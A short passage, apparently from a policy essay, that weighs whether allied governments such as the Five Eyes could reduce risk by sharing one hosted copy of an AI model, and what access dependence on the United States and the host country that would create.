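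Allies could limit the number of copies by sharing one. Scientists at Livermore and Sandia use the copy of o3 at Los Alamos over a classified network, and Five Eyes members could similarly use one copy in Britain or Canada. That would add one foreign holder instead of four, and the risk in the example would be 5.95%. An American order to a developer wouldn't stop the shared copy from running, but Australia would need permission from the country holding it. A government worried mainly about sudden decisions in Washington might accept that, since it would lose the model only if both the United States and the host country cut off its access.
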